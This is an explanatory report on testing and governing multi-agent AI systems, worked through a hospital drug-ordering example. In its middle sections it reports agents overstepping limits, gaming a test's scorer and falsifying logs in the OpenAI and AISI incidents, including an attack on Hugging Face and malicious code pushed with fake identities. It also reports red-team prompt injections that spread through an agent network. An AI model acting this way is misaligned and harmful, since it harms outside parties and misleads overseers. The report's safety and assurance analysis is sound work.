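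A rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high anyway, because at 1,000 drafts a day it allows one harmful order every day. To support a claim of one every ten days, the hospital would need 30,000 clean runs on ordinary drafts. Only 2% of those drafts, or 600, would be harmful, and the rest would provide little evidence of whether the checks catch harmful ones. Testing 600 harmful drafts would therefore give nearly the same evidence about missed errors, as long as they resemble the harmful drafts that the ordering agent produces. Harmless drafts still need a separate test, since wrongly rejecting one can leave a patient without a drug.

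### Choosing what happens in a run

Running the same easy prescription 3,000 times would prove very little. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes three levels of detail for test scenarios. For the hospital, a functional scenario might be "a kidney result arrives after the doctor has approved the dose". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a delay of 0 to 72 hours. A concrete scenario has a single value, such as 14 hours, and is the only kind that testers can run.

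The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 also divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. Verification covers the known unsafe scenarios, while validation looks for unknown ones. Random sampling is a poor way to find these because they are so rare.

Hodge and colleagues use language models to search for hazards. One model writes a scenario from the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings, a second model criticises it, and a simulator runs the corrected version. The software then either varies a scenario that caused trouble or tries a new one. They report that this method found hazards at a higher rate than the baselines. Their scenarios place obstacles in a robot's way, so the result may not carry over to a hospital, where much of the danger comes from how records are worded. Both models may also overlook the same kinds of case.

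The simulation has to represent reality accurately enough for its purpose, though Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even a crude simulator exposed faults in a robot's navigation. Such a simulator can still be useless for estimating how often a fault occurs. The hospital should also keep the faults it finds separate from its estimates of how often they occur. If a search deliberately collects strange cases and 8% of them fail, the failure rate on an ordinary day may be far lower.

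### When one run affects another

The calculation above assumes independent runs, so it does not hold when agents share memory across runs. Suppose the ordering agent saves a note after each prescription and reads its old notes before the next one. In run 12, it happens to save a reminder to check the latest kidney result, and it then handles the next 2,988 runs correctly. The tester has 3,000 clean runs, but nearly all of them show how the agent performs with that note. On the ward, a copy without the note might fail to check the kidney result on its first day. Conversely, one bad note can lead to hundreds of failures, all from the same cause.

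The formula used earlier for AI judges roughly estimates the loss. Suppose the tester clears the memory after every 100 runs, and outcomes within each batch have a correlation of 0.1. Each batch then counts as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 9 independent runs, and all 3,000 runs count as about 275. If none of them fail, the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 90.

The simplest remedy is to restore every agent, database and shared file to the same saved state before each run. This makes the runs independent, but the tests then can't show how the agents behave after months of accumulated notes, which may be what the hospital most wants to know. To test that, the hospital has to count a whole month as one run. Three thousand such runs would take 250 years of ward time, so the months have to be simulated. If the hospital can simulate only 100 months and finds no failures,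 that supports a failure rate below about 3% a month.

Resetting the agents doesn't help if they can leave information somewhere the tester forgot to reset, such as a cache, a shared log or a website. Real people are also hard to reset. A doctor who notices one planted error will probably read the next few drafts more carefully.

### Attacks on a network of agents

Some tests need a system that has been running for a while. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes how testers red-teamed, or deliberately attacked, an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents posted in a public forum, sent private messages, made payments and traded goods. A timer activated each one every few minutes. The agents had weeks of history and established reputations when the testers began.

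In the first attack, the testers sent one agent a message with instructions to disclose private data and pass the instructions on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data. It then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used over 100 language model calls, at the expense of the people the agents worked for.

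In the second attack, the testers persuaded one agent to post a false accusation about another. The post received 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents invented supporting evidence. One agent that objected got more downvotes than upvotes.

Next, the testers created three accounts with official-sounding names and had them vouch for one another in a fake audit. Many agents disclosed information because the accounts agreed. The three confirmations seemed independent but came from one source, which makes this an extreme case of correlated checkers. Finally, the testers asked an agent to question a second agent on an innocent pretext. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and nothing in the agents' conversation showed who had started it.

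Microsoft Research's claim that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of these failures is slightly too strong. A tester could send a single agent a suspicious message and see whether it hands over private data. But the tester couldn't see the message return to its starting point, 42 agents join a false accusation, or the attacker's name disappear after one step.

Small differences between agents can also have large effects in a network. Suppose each agent that receives a bad message passes it to one new agent with probability q. In a large network, the message reaches 1/(1 − q) agents on average, which is 2 agents if q is 50% and 10 if q is 90%. A single-agent test would show that agents with the higher q forward bad messages 1.8 times as often, but in the network those messages reach five times as many agents.

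The exercise covered too few attacks to estimate how often such attacks would succeed. Its results also don't separate the effect of the network from that of the models. In an earlier simulated marketplace, Microsoft Research found smaller models such as GPT-4o vulnerable to hidden instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. The agents on the platform ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of the GPT-5 class, so more resistant agents might have done better.

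The attacks also changed the network. They prompted a discussion about security, and one agent wrote a statement on privacy that became a top post. Other agents later used language from the statement to refuse attacks that had worked before. The later attacks therefore tested a different system from the earlier ones. A tester who wants to compare two attacks has to start both from the same saved state.

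The hospital can run a harmless version of the first test in the simulation. A tester adds a false but recognisable statement to one patient's record, such as an allergy to an invented drug, and lets the agents work for a simulated week. The tester then counts the summaries, orders and messages that repeat the statement, measures how long it goes unquestioned, and checks whether the logs are good enough to trace it to the original entry.

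### The test environment and the outsiders it can reach

The discussion so far assumes that a test affects only the system under test. Two incidents in July 2026 show why an assessor has to check that assumption.

The first began during cybersecurity tests of several OpenAI models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

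The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. Hugging Face and Modal had no part in the test.

The tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible by mistake. Unsolvable tasks are as much a part of the test as the agents, and an assessor who looked only at the models would miss the tasks' effect.

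The people running the test were part of it too. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed activity on an earlier message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. In the hazard analysis's terms, a link between the two groups was missing.

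The numbers are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their data lacked some of the relevant activity. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that METR itself describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under test had falsified entries, always on a small scale. A test log is therefore weaker evidence if the agents being tested can affect its contents.

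The second incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

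Unlike OpenAI, the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and arranged for the developers' safety filters to be off, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement soon enough. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear to the agent to have no permitted solution. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the error can't fully explain their behaviour.

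| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Even if the 44 runs in the last row had been independent, their clean result would support only an average rate below about 7%. Not all of the 122 runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and agents in later runs found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they aren't 19 separate pieces of evidence.

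In both incidents, outsiders were part of the system although the test plan didn't include them. The software maintainer, like the hospital's doctor, acted as an approver. He didn't know that a test was under way. His refusal was the last safeguard against the malicious code in that project, and nobody had checked how reliable he was.

An assessor should therefore draw the boundary around everything the agents can reach or change during a test. The inventory should list shared servers, logs, scoring software, the staff who watch the test, and any outside person or company the agents can connect to. AISI (2026) wrote in a follow-up that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The institute now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

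The hospital's tests could cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. If a simulated shortage led the restocking agent to send a real order, the supplier might ship drugs that another hospital needed. Before the first run, the tester should replace the supplier's ordering system with a simulated one and confirm, without relying on the agent, that no test message can reach the real system.

### Simulated and real people

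Once the hospital has removed outsiders from the test, it needs to replace them, usually with a language model instructed to act as a supplier's clerk, a nurse or a doctor. The model can handle thousands of drafts overnight, and the tester can put it in situations that would be dangerous or unfair to impose on a real person.

But the agents under test may treat simulated people differently from real ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the institute's exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were real, and its reasons were invalid both times. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results.

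Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the agent's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is probably weaker evidence, because an agent that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would on the ward.

A simulated doctor can also match real doctors' overall miss rate but miss different drafts. Suppose the tester gives 200 harmful drafts to the checking agent, to real doctors and to a simulated doctor. The agent misses 10, and the real and simulated doctors each miss 20, so the simulation looks accurate. But the real doctors miss 5 of the agent's 10, while the simulated one misses only 1. At 20 harmful drafts a day, the simulation predicts that one harmful order will get past both checks every ten days, but the real rate is one every two days. If the simulated doctor runs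 on the same model as the checking agent, the simulation could instead predict too many harmful orders. The tester should therefore compare which drafts the simulated and real doctors miss, as well as how many.

Testing with real people takes too long to replace simulation. At 4 minutes a draft, a doctor needs 200 hours to review 3,000 drafts, and covering all 30 pairwise configurations would take 6,000 hours. The hospital will have to choose a few configurations to test with doctors, such as the one it expects to use most and the one that did worst in simulation. It should also spread the work over many doctors, because 3,000 drafts reviewed by ten doctors are evidence about only ten people.

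An older experiment shows what can emerge only when real people work in a group. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Shirado and Christakis had 4,000 people play an online game in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Each player had to choose a colour different from all their neighbours' colours, but could see only those neighbours' colours. In most of the networks, simple programs (bots) filled three of the positions. Shirado and Christakis varied the bots' positions and how often they chose a colour at random.

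Bots that behaved slightly randomly and sat in central positions cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. A test of one bot would have suggested that randomness slows groups down, since a random choice often clashes with a neighbour's colour. Instead, it helped groups escape arrangements in which each player had done their best locally but the network as a whole remained unsolved. It also changed how people played with one another, including people with no direct connection to a bot.

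These bots were far simpler than today's agents, and choosing colours is nothing like treating patients, so the hospital shouldn't add random behaviour to its ordering agent. But it could copy the experiment's design. Shirado and Christakis counted each group as one result, compared groups with and without bots, and measured whether the group succeeded. The hospital could count each whole shift as one result. It could randomly assign 20 teams to work a simulated night with the checking agent and 20 to work without it, then compare the doses that patients would have received. With 40 results, the trial could detect only a large difference, but that difference would include the effects of any changes in how the doctor, nurse and pharmacist work with one another.

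Staff may be more careful than usual because they know they are being tested. The hospital can reduce this effect by telling them that some shifts will contain planted errors, without saying which shifts, and by running shifts long enough for people to get tired.

### Limited operation

The last stage involves real patients, so the hospital should begin with one ward, drugs whose effects it can reverse, and a pharmacist who reviews every draft before the nurse gives anything. Doctors should keep practising on paper during this stage in case the hospital has to switch the agents off.

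A short trial without an accident is weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose the ward produces 50 drafts a day, and the agent and doctor together let through 1 harmful order per 2,000 drafts, the rate in the earlier example with overlapping errors. Over 60 days and 3,000 drafts, the pharmacist should find about 1.5 harmful orders on average, but there is a 22% chance of finding none. If the pharmacist finds none, a manager could easily conclude that the pharmacist's review is unnecessary.

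The hospital can learn more from more frequent events. If 2% of drafts are harmful and the checking agent misses 5% of them, the ward should see about 60 harmful drafts in 60 days, about 3 of them unflagged. If the pharmacist finds 9 unflagged, the error rates from the earlier tests were almost certainly too low, since chance alone would produce 9 or more in less than 1% of such trials. The hospital should write down these predictions before the trial starts, then stop and investigate if the results differ much from them, even if no patient has been harmed.

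Each expansion needs its own trial because some problems appear only at larger scale, as Waymo found with its confirmation requests. The hospital could double the number of wards at each step and check the doctors' waiting times before expanding again. Before the pharmacist stops reviewing every draft, the hospital should hold one more trial in which the pharmacist still reviews each draft without the doctor knowing, since a doctor who expects a second check may read less carefully. The hospital continues monitoring after the last ward joins.

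## Keeping assurance valid as agents and organisations change

By the time the last ward joins, the system may have changed since the hospital tested it. A vendor can replace a model overnight, and the old test report will not show the change. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance what evidence it should stop relying on after each kind of change.

An organisation can keep its assurance valid most easily if it has recorded the scope and assumptions of every test. After a change, an assessor can then check whether the change affects any of these.

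| Trigger | Evidence that expires | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Tests of that agent's behaviour, and every pair or whole-system test that included it | Limits that something outside the model enforces, and separate tests of other agents |
| New tool or permission | Claims that the agent cannot do something, and tests of any task in which it might use the tool | Separate tests of other agents |
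| New participant | The inventory, the hazard analysis and whole-system tests | Tests of single agents and pairs whose inputs stay the same |
| Changed human role | Miss rates and waiting times for that role, and any check that relies on that person's decisions | Tests of single agents |
| Ability seen outside the capability envelope | Claims that assumed the agent lacked the ability, and records the agent could have altered | Tests that don't depend on the missing limit |
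| Incident | The claim that the incident contradicts, and other claims with the same faulty assumption | Evidence about unrelated hazards |

A new tool can change how an agent does its existing tasks. If a vendor gives the ordering agent web search, the agent may start looking up doses online instead of in the hospital's guidelines. Dose tests run before the change would then no longer show how the agent works.

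Expired evidence can still help the hospital decide what to test first, but the hospital can't add it to new results. If an agent completed 3,000 clean runs before an update and 300 after it, only the 300 count as evidence about the current agent. They support a failure rate below about 1 in 100, while counting all 3,300 would wrongly suggest a rate below about 1 in 1,000.

An incident doesn't always contradict a claim about how often something happens. Suppose the safety case allows for one harmful order every ten days. One such order in ten days would be consistent with that rate, but four or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Analysts should still review the hazard list after even a single incident, in case it happened in a way they had not considered.

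Re-testing after every update is expensive. A full round of 18,000 runs, with one version of each agent, costs $9,000. If three vendors each update monthly on different days, the hospital needs 36 rounds, which cost $324,000 a year. If they all release on the same day once a quarter, it needs four rounds, which cost $36,000 a year. The cheaper schedule leaves known faults in place for longer, so urgent security fixes need a faster route.

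Some evidence also goes out of date without any single event to act as a trigger. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later it competes for scarce slots with dozens of agents that have adapted their strategies. In the hospital, doctors' habits and the ordering agent's saved notes change just as gradually. Every item of evidence therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of triggers.

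### The restocking agent joins

The hospital has 12 ordered pairs of participants before the supplier's restocking agent joins and 20 afterwards. The analysts need to examine the eight new pairs and then look for hazards that involve the new agent and two or more others.

The ordering agent's tests on kidney results remain valid, because the new agent has no access to the laboratory system. The whole-system tests are no longer valid. It is less clear whether the checking agent's 5% miss rate still holds. The hospital measured it when nearly every draft was for a first-choice drug, but the ordering agent now reads the stock list and drafts substitutes when a drug runs low. Suppose the checking agent misses 15% of harmful drafts for substitutes, and such drafts come to make up 30% of all harmful drafts. Its overall miss rate then rises to 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%, although nobody has changed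 the checking agent.

The nurse's role changes too, because entering doses late can now affect deliveries. Adding the new participant has therefore set off a second trigger, which the hospital could easily miss if it looked only at the software.

### An update nobody announced

Some months later, the company that runs the supplier's restocking agent replaces its model overnight. Where the old model wrote "due Thursday" beside a delayed drug, the new one writes "unavailable", which is also true. But the ordering agent treats "unavailable" as meaning withdrawn and drafts a substitute that interacts with many other drugs, so the checking agent flags more drafts. The doctor now gets 14 escalations an hour instead of 12. Over the next few days the average wait rises from 16 minutes towards 56, and a patient with sepsis gets an antibiotic too late.

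After the update, the hospital should have stopped relying on the restocking agent's own tests, its pair tests with the ordering agent and the whole-system tests. It could still have relied on the permission that keeps the restocking agent out of patient records, and on the doctor's miss rate measured at 12 escalations an hour, though not as evidence of the miss rate at 14. Nobody told the hospital about the update, so it kept relying on all the earlier tests and measurements as well as the permission.

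The simplest protection is a version number in every message, which the hospital's software can compare with the version the hospital tested. This depends on the supplier reporting the number correctly, so the hospital should also test for changes in behaviour. Suppose it sends 100 test cases each night to a copy of the agent that the supplier keeps on the same version as the live one. If an update changes the answer in 3% of possible cases, one night's test has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it changes 1%, the chance is about 63%. The hospital should use different cases each night, because a fixed set could miss the same change every time.

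It can also monitor its own figures. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with an internal baseline, which stays meaningful even when the environment changes. Here, the pharmacy would have noticed the problem on the first day from a sudden rise in the share of drafts for second-choice drugs, whoever had caused it.

### Four practices under stress

Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that become harder when agents interact. Attribution means establishing which agents, and which people or organisations behind them, caused an outcome. Authorisation ensures that each agent acts with a mandate from someone entitled to give it. Oversight keeps the agents' activity visible to people who can understand it and intervene. Evaluation establishes whether the system is fit for its purpose, at the start and throughout its use.

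Attribution can fail in three ways. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. The late antibiotic is close to the third case. The restocking agent wrote something true, the ordering agent avoided a drug it treated as withdrawn, the checking agent flagged risky drafts and the doctor worked through the list. Better logs would record all of this but would not identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that someone has to answer for the stock list even if an investigation cannot blame a particular agent.

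Authorisation can become out of date during a task. In one of the report's examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates, its manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the beginning, so it closes a deal above the new limit. To prevent this, agents should check their authority again before every action that needs permission. This also helps when an agent without a permission asks another agent to act for it, because the second agent must then confirm that the request is authorised.

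To assess oversight, Reid and colleagues suggest a useful test of the review process. Reviewers receive a sample of completed cases and reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The hospital can measure how long this takes and how often they get it right. If experienced pharmacists need two days to explain one late antibiotic, the logs aren't good enough for supervising a live ward.

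Evaluation has to cover the whole system, as the hospital's staged tests do. That becomes difficult when part of the system belongs to someone else.

The next table shows what an organisation can do in each governance tier. The controls are cumulative, so after the supplier joins, the hospital still needs the controls in the first column for its own agents.

| Practice | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
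|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Log the full chain of actions and give every agent a named owner | Join signed logs from each organisation through a shared identity system | Identify its own agents and use voluntary identity standards |
| Authorisation | Recheck permission at each privileged action | Agree on the meaning of terms, confirm deals before committing and allow time to cancel | Cap its own agents' spending, computing and number of copies |
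| Oversight | Limit reviewers' workload and let them stop agents | Share incident reports and monitor patterns across organisations | Require its own agents to explain their exchanges in readable language |
| Evaluation | Test the whole system | Test jointly, or against simulated partners | Test against hostile partners and keep updating the tests |

The hospital can implement the first column by itself. Most of the second needs the supplier's agreement. In the third, the hospital can control only its own agents and has to treat every other agent as potentially hostile.

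The report also names open problems in each tier. Even within one organisation, there are no accepted methods for evaluating a whole system of agents, and risk assessors have to approve activities that nobody can list in full. Training may also make agents' written reasoning harder for people to read. Companies rarely share failures they discover internally, which matters a great deal for the hospital because another customer of the same supplier might have had trouble with the word "unavailable" a week earlier.

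When organisations share rules, incompatible identity systems from different vendors can prevent their agents from working together. No established test environment lets independent organisations enter their own agents. In open environments, nobody has the standing to issue identities that everyone accepts. Reid and colleagues compare this with Let's Encrypt, a free service that made certificates for encrypted websites almost universal. Agents have no equivalent, and their credentials are also difficult to withdraw once issued. This tier also lacks reputation systems that resist fake identities, ways to halt or reverse a failure across several platforms, and ways to detect when a few agents are gaining too much influence. Agents may also develop conventions among themselves that people can't read.

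### What to record

To reconstruct the late antibiotic, an investigator has to combine records from several systems.

| Record | What it should show |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which running copy acted, and for which organisation |
| Delegation chain | Who asked for each action, and the authority they had at that moment |
| Messages | What each agent received, including entries in shared files, and how it interpreted them |
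| Versions | The model, instructions and tools each agent was using |
| Human decisions | What the person saw, what they decided and when, and how many other cases were waiting |

It is easy to leave agents' interpretations out of a log. A log of messages alone would show that the ordering agent received the word "unavailable", but not that it took the word to mean "withdrawn". Agents' explanations can be inaccurate, so an investigator should treat a logged interpretation as a lead and try to reproduce it in a test.

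Each entry should also identify the event that led to it, so that an investigator can trace a flag back to a draft, and the draft back to the stock list. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) includes this "parent event identifier" in its minimum record, along with identifiers for the run and the task. However, the paper's own system doesn't yet record which model produced an event, so in the hospital its records would not show the overnight update.

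*Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes an OWASP requirement to log the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. These fields are a good minimum for human decisions, but they would not show that the doctor had a long list or whether the kidney result was on the screen.

A record's value as evidence depends on who writes it as well as what it contains. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "A doctor approves every prescription" is too vague. A hospital could check the claim that every dose the ward's drug cabinet released in March matched an approval that a signed-in doctor had already given for that patient, drug and dose.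 The evidence would come from the hospital's approval server and the cabinet's own log, and the ordering agent must not be able to write to either.

A dose released by the cabinet contradicts the claim if the approval log is complete and has no matching entry. If the server lost an hour of its log, it may be impossible to tell whether the claim is true. To support the claim, the hospital has to show that the records cover every dose and that every dose conforms.

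Zhao uses an invented example to show the difference between a click and an authorisation. A law firm's agent emails a document to a journalist. The agent's log contains a user's confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one. The firm's policy requires permission from that server, so the confirmation isn't enough. Similarly, if the ordering agent logs "doctor confirmed", the hospital has evidence only that the agent recorded a confirmation, and still has to find the doctor's approval.

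Tamper-proofing measures such as digital signatures can reveal that someone altered a log after it was signed, but not that an agent acted without recording it. To find missing entries, the hospital has to compare the log with an independent record, such as the cabinet's, and look for entries in either one that are missing from the other.

Inaccurate clocks can also make events appear in the wrong order. In another of Zhao's examples, the server records an approval at 10:02:11 and the mail system delivers the email at 10:02:15. If the server's clock were five seconds fast, it would record the approval at 10:02:16, and a proper approval would appear to come after the delivery. Organisations that combine their logs need to synchronise their clocks and state how accurate those clocks are.

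### Where logging and identity standards stand

The main international standard on this subject, ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, is close to completion. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), its committee circulated a draft for voting in November 2025, and the standard had reached the final draft stage by June 2026. Zhao's reference list has it at stage 50.20, the final ballot, from 28 August 2026.

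The November draft, which CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) reproduces in part, requires logs to make connections between events traceable where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. It lists interacting AI systems and handoffs of decisions as possible sources of log entries, and notes that interactions with other AI systems can change which events are relevant. This helps with a mixed system, but each organisation chooses which events to log based on its own risk assessment. If neither the hospital nor the supplier considers the wording of the stock list a risk, both could follow the draft and log nothing useful about it.

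Europe is preparing a companion standard, prEN 18229-1, meant to give organisations a recognised way to meet the EU AI Act's logging duties. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that its public enquiry ran until 20 August 2026. According to VDE, the German electrotechnical association, the draft distinguishes changes inside an AI system from changes in its users or environment. For the ordering agent, the supplier's update is a change of the second kind. The standard could help considerably if it leads developers to log changes in neighbouring agents.

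Work on identity is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) includes research on authenticating and identifying agents, and NIST accepted comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation until 2 April 2026. A concept paper sets out a problem and possible approaches, so an assessor can't test conformity against it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols, has a more detailed draft. Zhao notes that the draft's minimum log covers the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A hospital that logged only this minimum would know that an agent had ordered a drug, but not the dose.

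*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that rules for vehicle cybersecurity already require end-to-end traceability, while agents in power systems, robotics and communication networks have no equivalent requirement. The paper predicts that the first rule covering several sectors will arrive only after an incident. The hospital shouldn't wait for that rule, since its contract with the supplier can require most of these records now.

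### Who answers for the composed system

The EU AI Act assigns most of its duties to providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it. A provider's original assessment may no longer be enough after a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that the provider had not planned for in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. An organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can take on the provider's duties.

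These definitions fit the case of the late antibiotic badly. The restocking agent changed, but it only manages stock and might not count as high-risk. The ordering agent might be high-risk, but nobody modified it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that the Act defines an AI system in the singular, so several connected services and a model count as one system with one provider and one deployer. On that reading, the hospital could be the provider of the whole system because it assembled the parts. If each agent is a separate system, each company has duties for its own product, but it is unclear who has duties for the connections between them. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

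Nannini and colleagues also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably while they run cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Providers have to distinguish changes they anticipated from changes that amount to a substantial modification, and they can't do so without records of how the agent's behaviour changed. The hospital should therefore ask whether the ordering agent's vendor can show what the agent's saved notes contained on a given date.

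Product liability law has a related difficulty. Srinivasan, then a master's student in law, argues in a blog post that the component parts doctrine assumes fixed parts that someone chose in advance. If one company's agent picks a second company's agent during a task, and that agent picks a third, nobody chose the whole combination. A court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer had assembled a product from parts it never specified.

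The argument is strongest for agents that find others at run time, but an agent can create the problem Srinivasan describes without ever choosing a partner. The assumption only half holds for the hospital's restocking agent. The hospital chose the agent, but the agent did not stay fixed, since the model that wrote "unavailable" wasn't the one the hospital had tested.

She proposes logging every handoff, giving each agent an identity traceable to its developer, and setting rules for dividing liability. One possible rule would presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer can show otherwise. That would give injured people someone to sue and encourage the developer to choose partners carefully. But the hospital has no coordinating agent. Its agents affect one another through shared records, so a court would still have to divide the fault.

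### What the contract should say

Until the law is clearer, the hospital and the supplier can settle much of this in their contract, which should cover at least the following points.

- **Notice of changes.** The supplier gives ten working days' notice before it changes the restocking agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions, and provides the new version for testing. For an urgent security fix it gives notice immediately, and the hospital orders stock by hand until it has run a short test.
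- **Shared logs.** Each side keeps and signs records of what its own agents do, with common identifiers and synchronised clocks. After an incident, each hands over the relevant part within a set time.
- **Authority to stop.** The pharmacist on duty can disconnect the restocking agent at any hour without asking the supplier. The supplier can also stop it but has to tell the pharmacy at once.

Ten days may seem reasonable to the hospital but impossible to a supplier with 200 customers. The supplier could keep the old version running for customers that have not finished testing, though it may charge for this. The supplier also depends on the company that runs the model, so it can promise notice only if that company gives it notice. The hospital should ask for evidence that each company further down the supply chain is also obliged to give notice.

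Signed logs also have limits. A signature commits the signer to the record's accuracy, which makes it harder for the supplier to change its account later, but Reid and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove that an action happened.

Disconnecting an agent can also cause harm. If the restocking agent stops on a Friday and nobody orders by hand, the ward may run out of a drug by Monday. The contract should therefore state who takes over the ordering and what happens to deliveries already on the way. If the agent has started other agents to do part of its work, the supplier has to stop those too. The hospital should practise the procedure, including at night.

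The contract also needs a rule for the period just after an incident. Under Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. An automatic update could destroy evidence of those causes. Both sides should agree to save each agent's version, memory and settings as soon as either reports an incident, and then suspend routine updates. Patient safety still comes first, and disconnecting an agent usually leaves the evidence intact.

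### Confidentiality and cost

A log detailed enough to show why the antibiotic was late would contain the patient's diagnosis, the doctor's decisions and perhaps the supplier's prices. The supplier does not need most of the medical details, and the hospital may have no right to share them. Each extra copy of the log also increases the risk of theft.

The hospital can reduce the information that crosses the boundary. Reid and colleagues suggest letting agents work with placeholders, such as "patient 17", while separate software keeps the real names. Each organisation can also keep its full messages and share only a digital fingerprint of each one. After an incident, an investigator both sides trust can check the originals against the fingerprints. Someone could work out a short, predictable message by trying likely phrases until one matched its fingerprint, so the software should add a secret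 random value to such messages before fingerprinting them.

Logging also takes computing power, and CEN-CENELEC's draft warns that it can slow the AI system down. Storage is probably less of a problem. If each of the hospital's 1,000 daily drafts leaves 200 kilobytes of records, a year's logs take up about 73 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Reading all the records would take 167 hours a day at ten minutes a draft. The hospital can therefore keep nearly everything, but it has to choose what people read, for instance 20 random cases a day and every case in which a patient came to harm.

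Choosing how long to keep the logs is harder. Deleting messages after 30 days would protect patients' privacy and leave enough time for most investigations of a single wrong dose. But if the pharmacy took three months to notice the drug shortage described in the hazard analysis, the record of the short delivery that started it would be gone. The hospital could delete patients' details early and keep the stock entries, agent versions and order quantities for several years, since these reveal little about any patient.

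## Rewriting the standard and judging conformity

The hospital's contract binds only the hospital and its supplier. Another hospital that buys the same restocking agent has to negotiate its own terms, and may not know that it should ask for notice of model changes. A standard could save it that work, but first a committee has to turn what the first hospital learned into requirements.

### Four ways to change a standard

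A committee can amend an existing component standard, which works well for problems that one vendor can fix alone. For example, an amendment could require the checking agent's vendor to state what the agent infers from a doctor's approval. But the vendor can't test its agent with every hospital's doctors. The hospital's three agents may also fall under three standards, whose committees could define "approval" differently.

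Another option is to keep the existing text and add a part about the assembled system. NIST is considering a similar split for SP 800-61, its guide to handling security incidents, because a secure system can still do harm. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A system-level part for the hospital could start from the vendors' test results and add joint tests. Someone has to be responsible for the assembly, though, and certificates must name the parts of the standard they cover. Otherwise, a vendor that met only the component part could advertise conformity with the whole standard.

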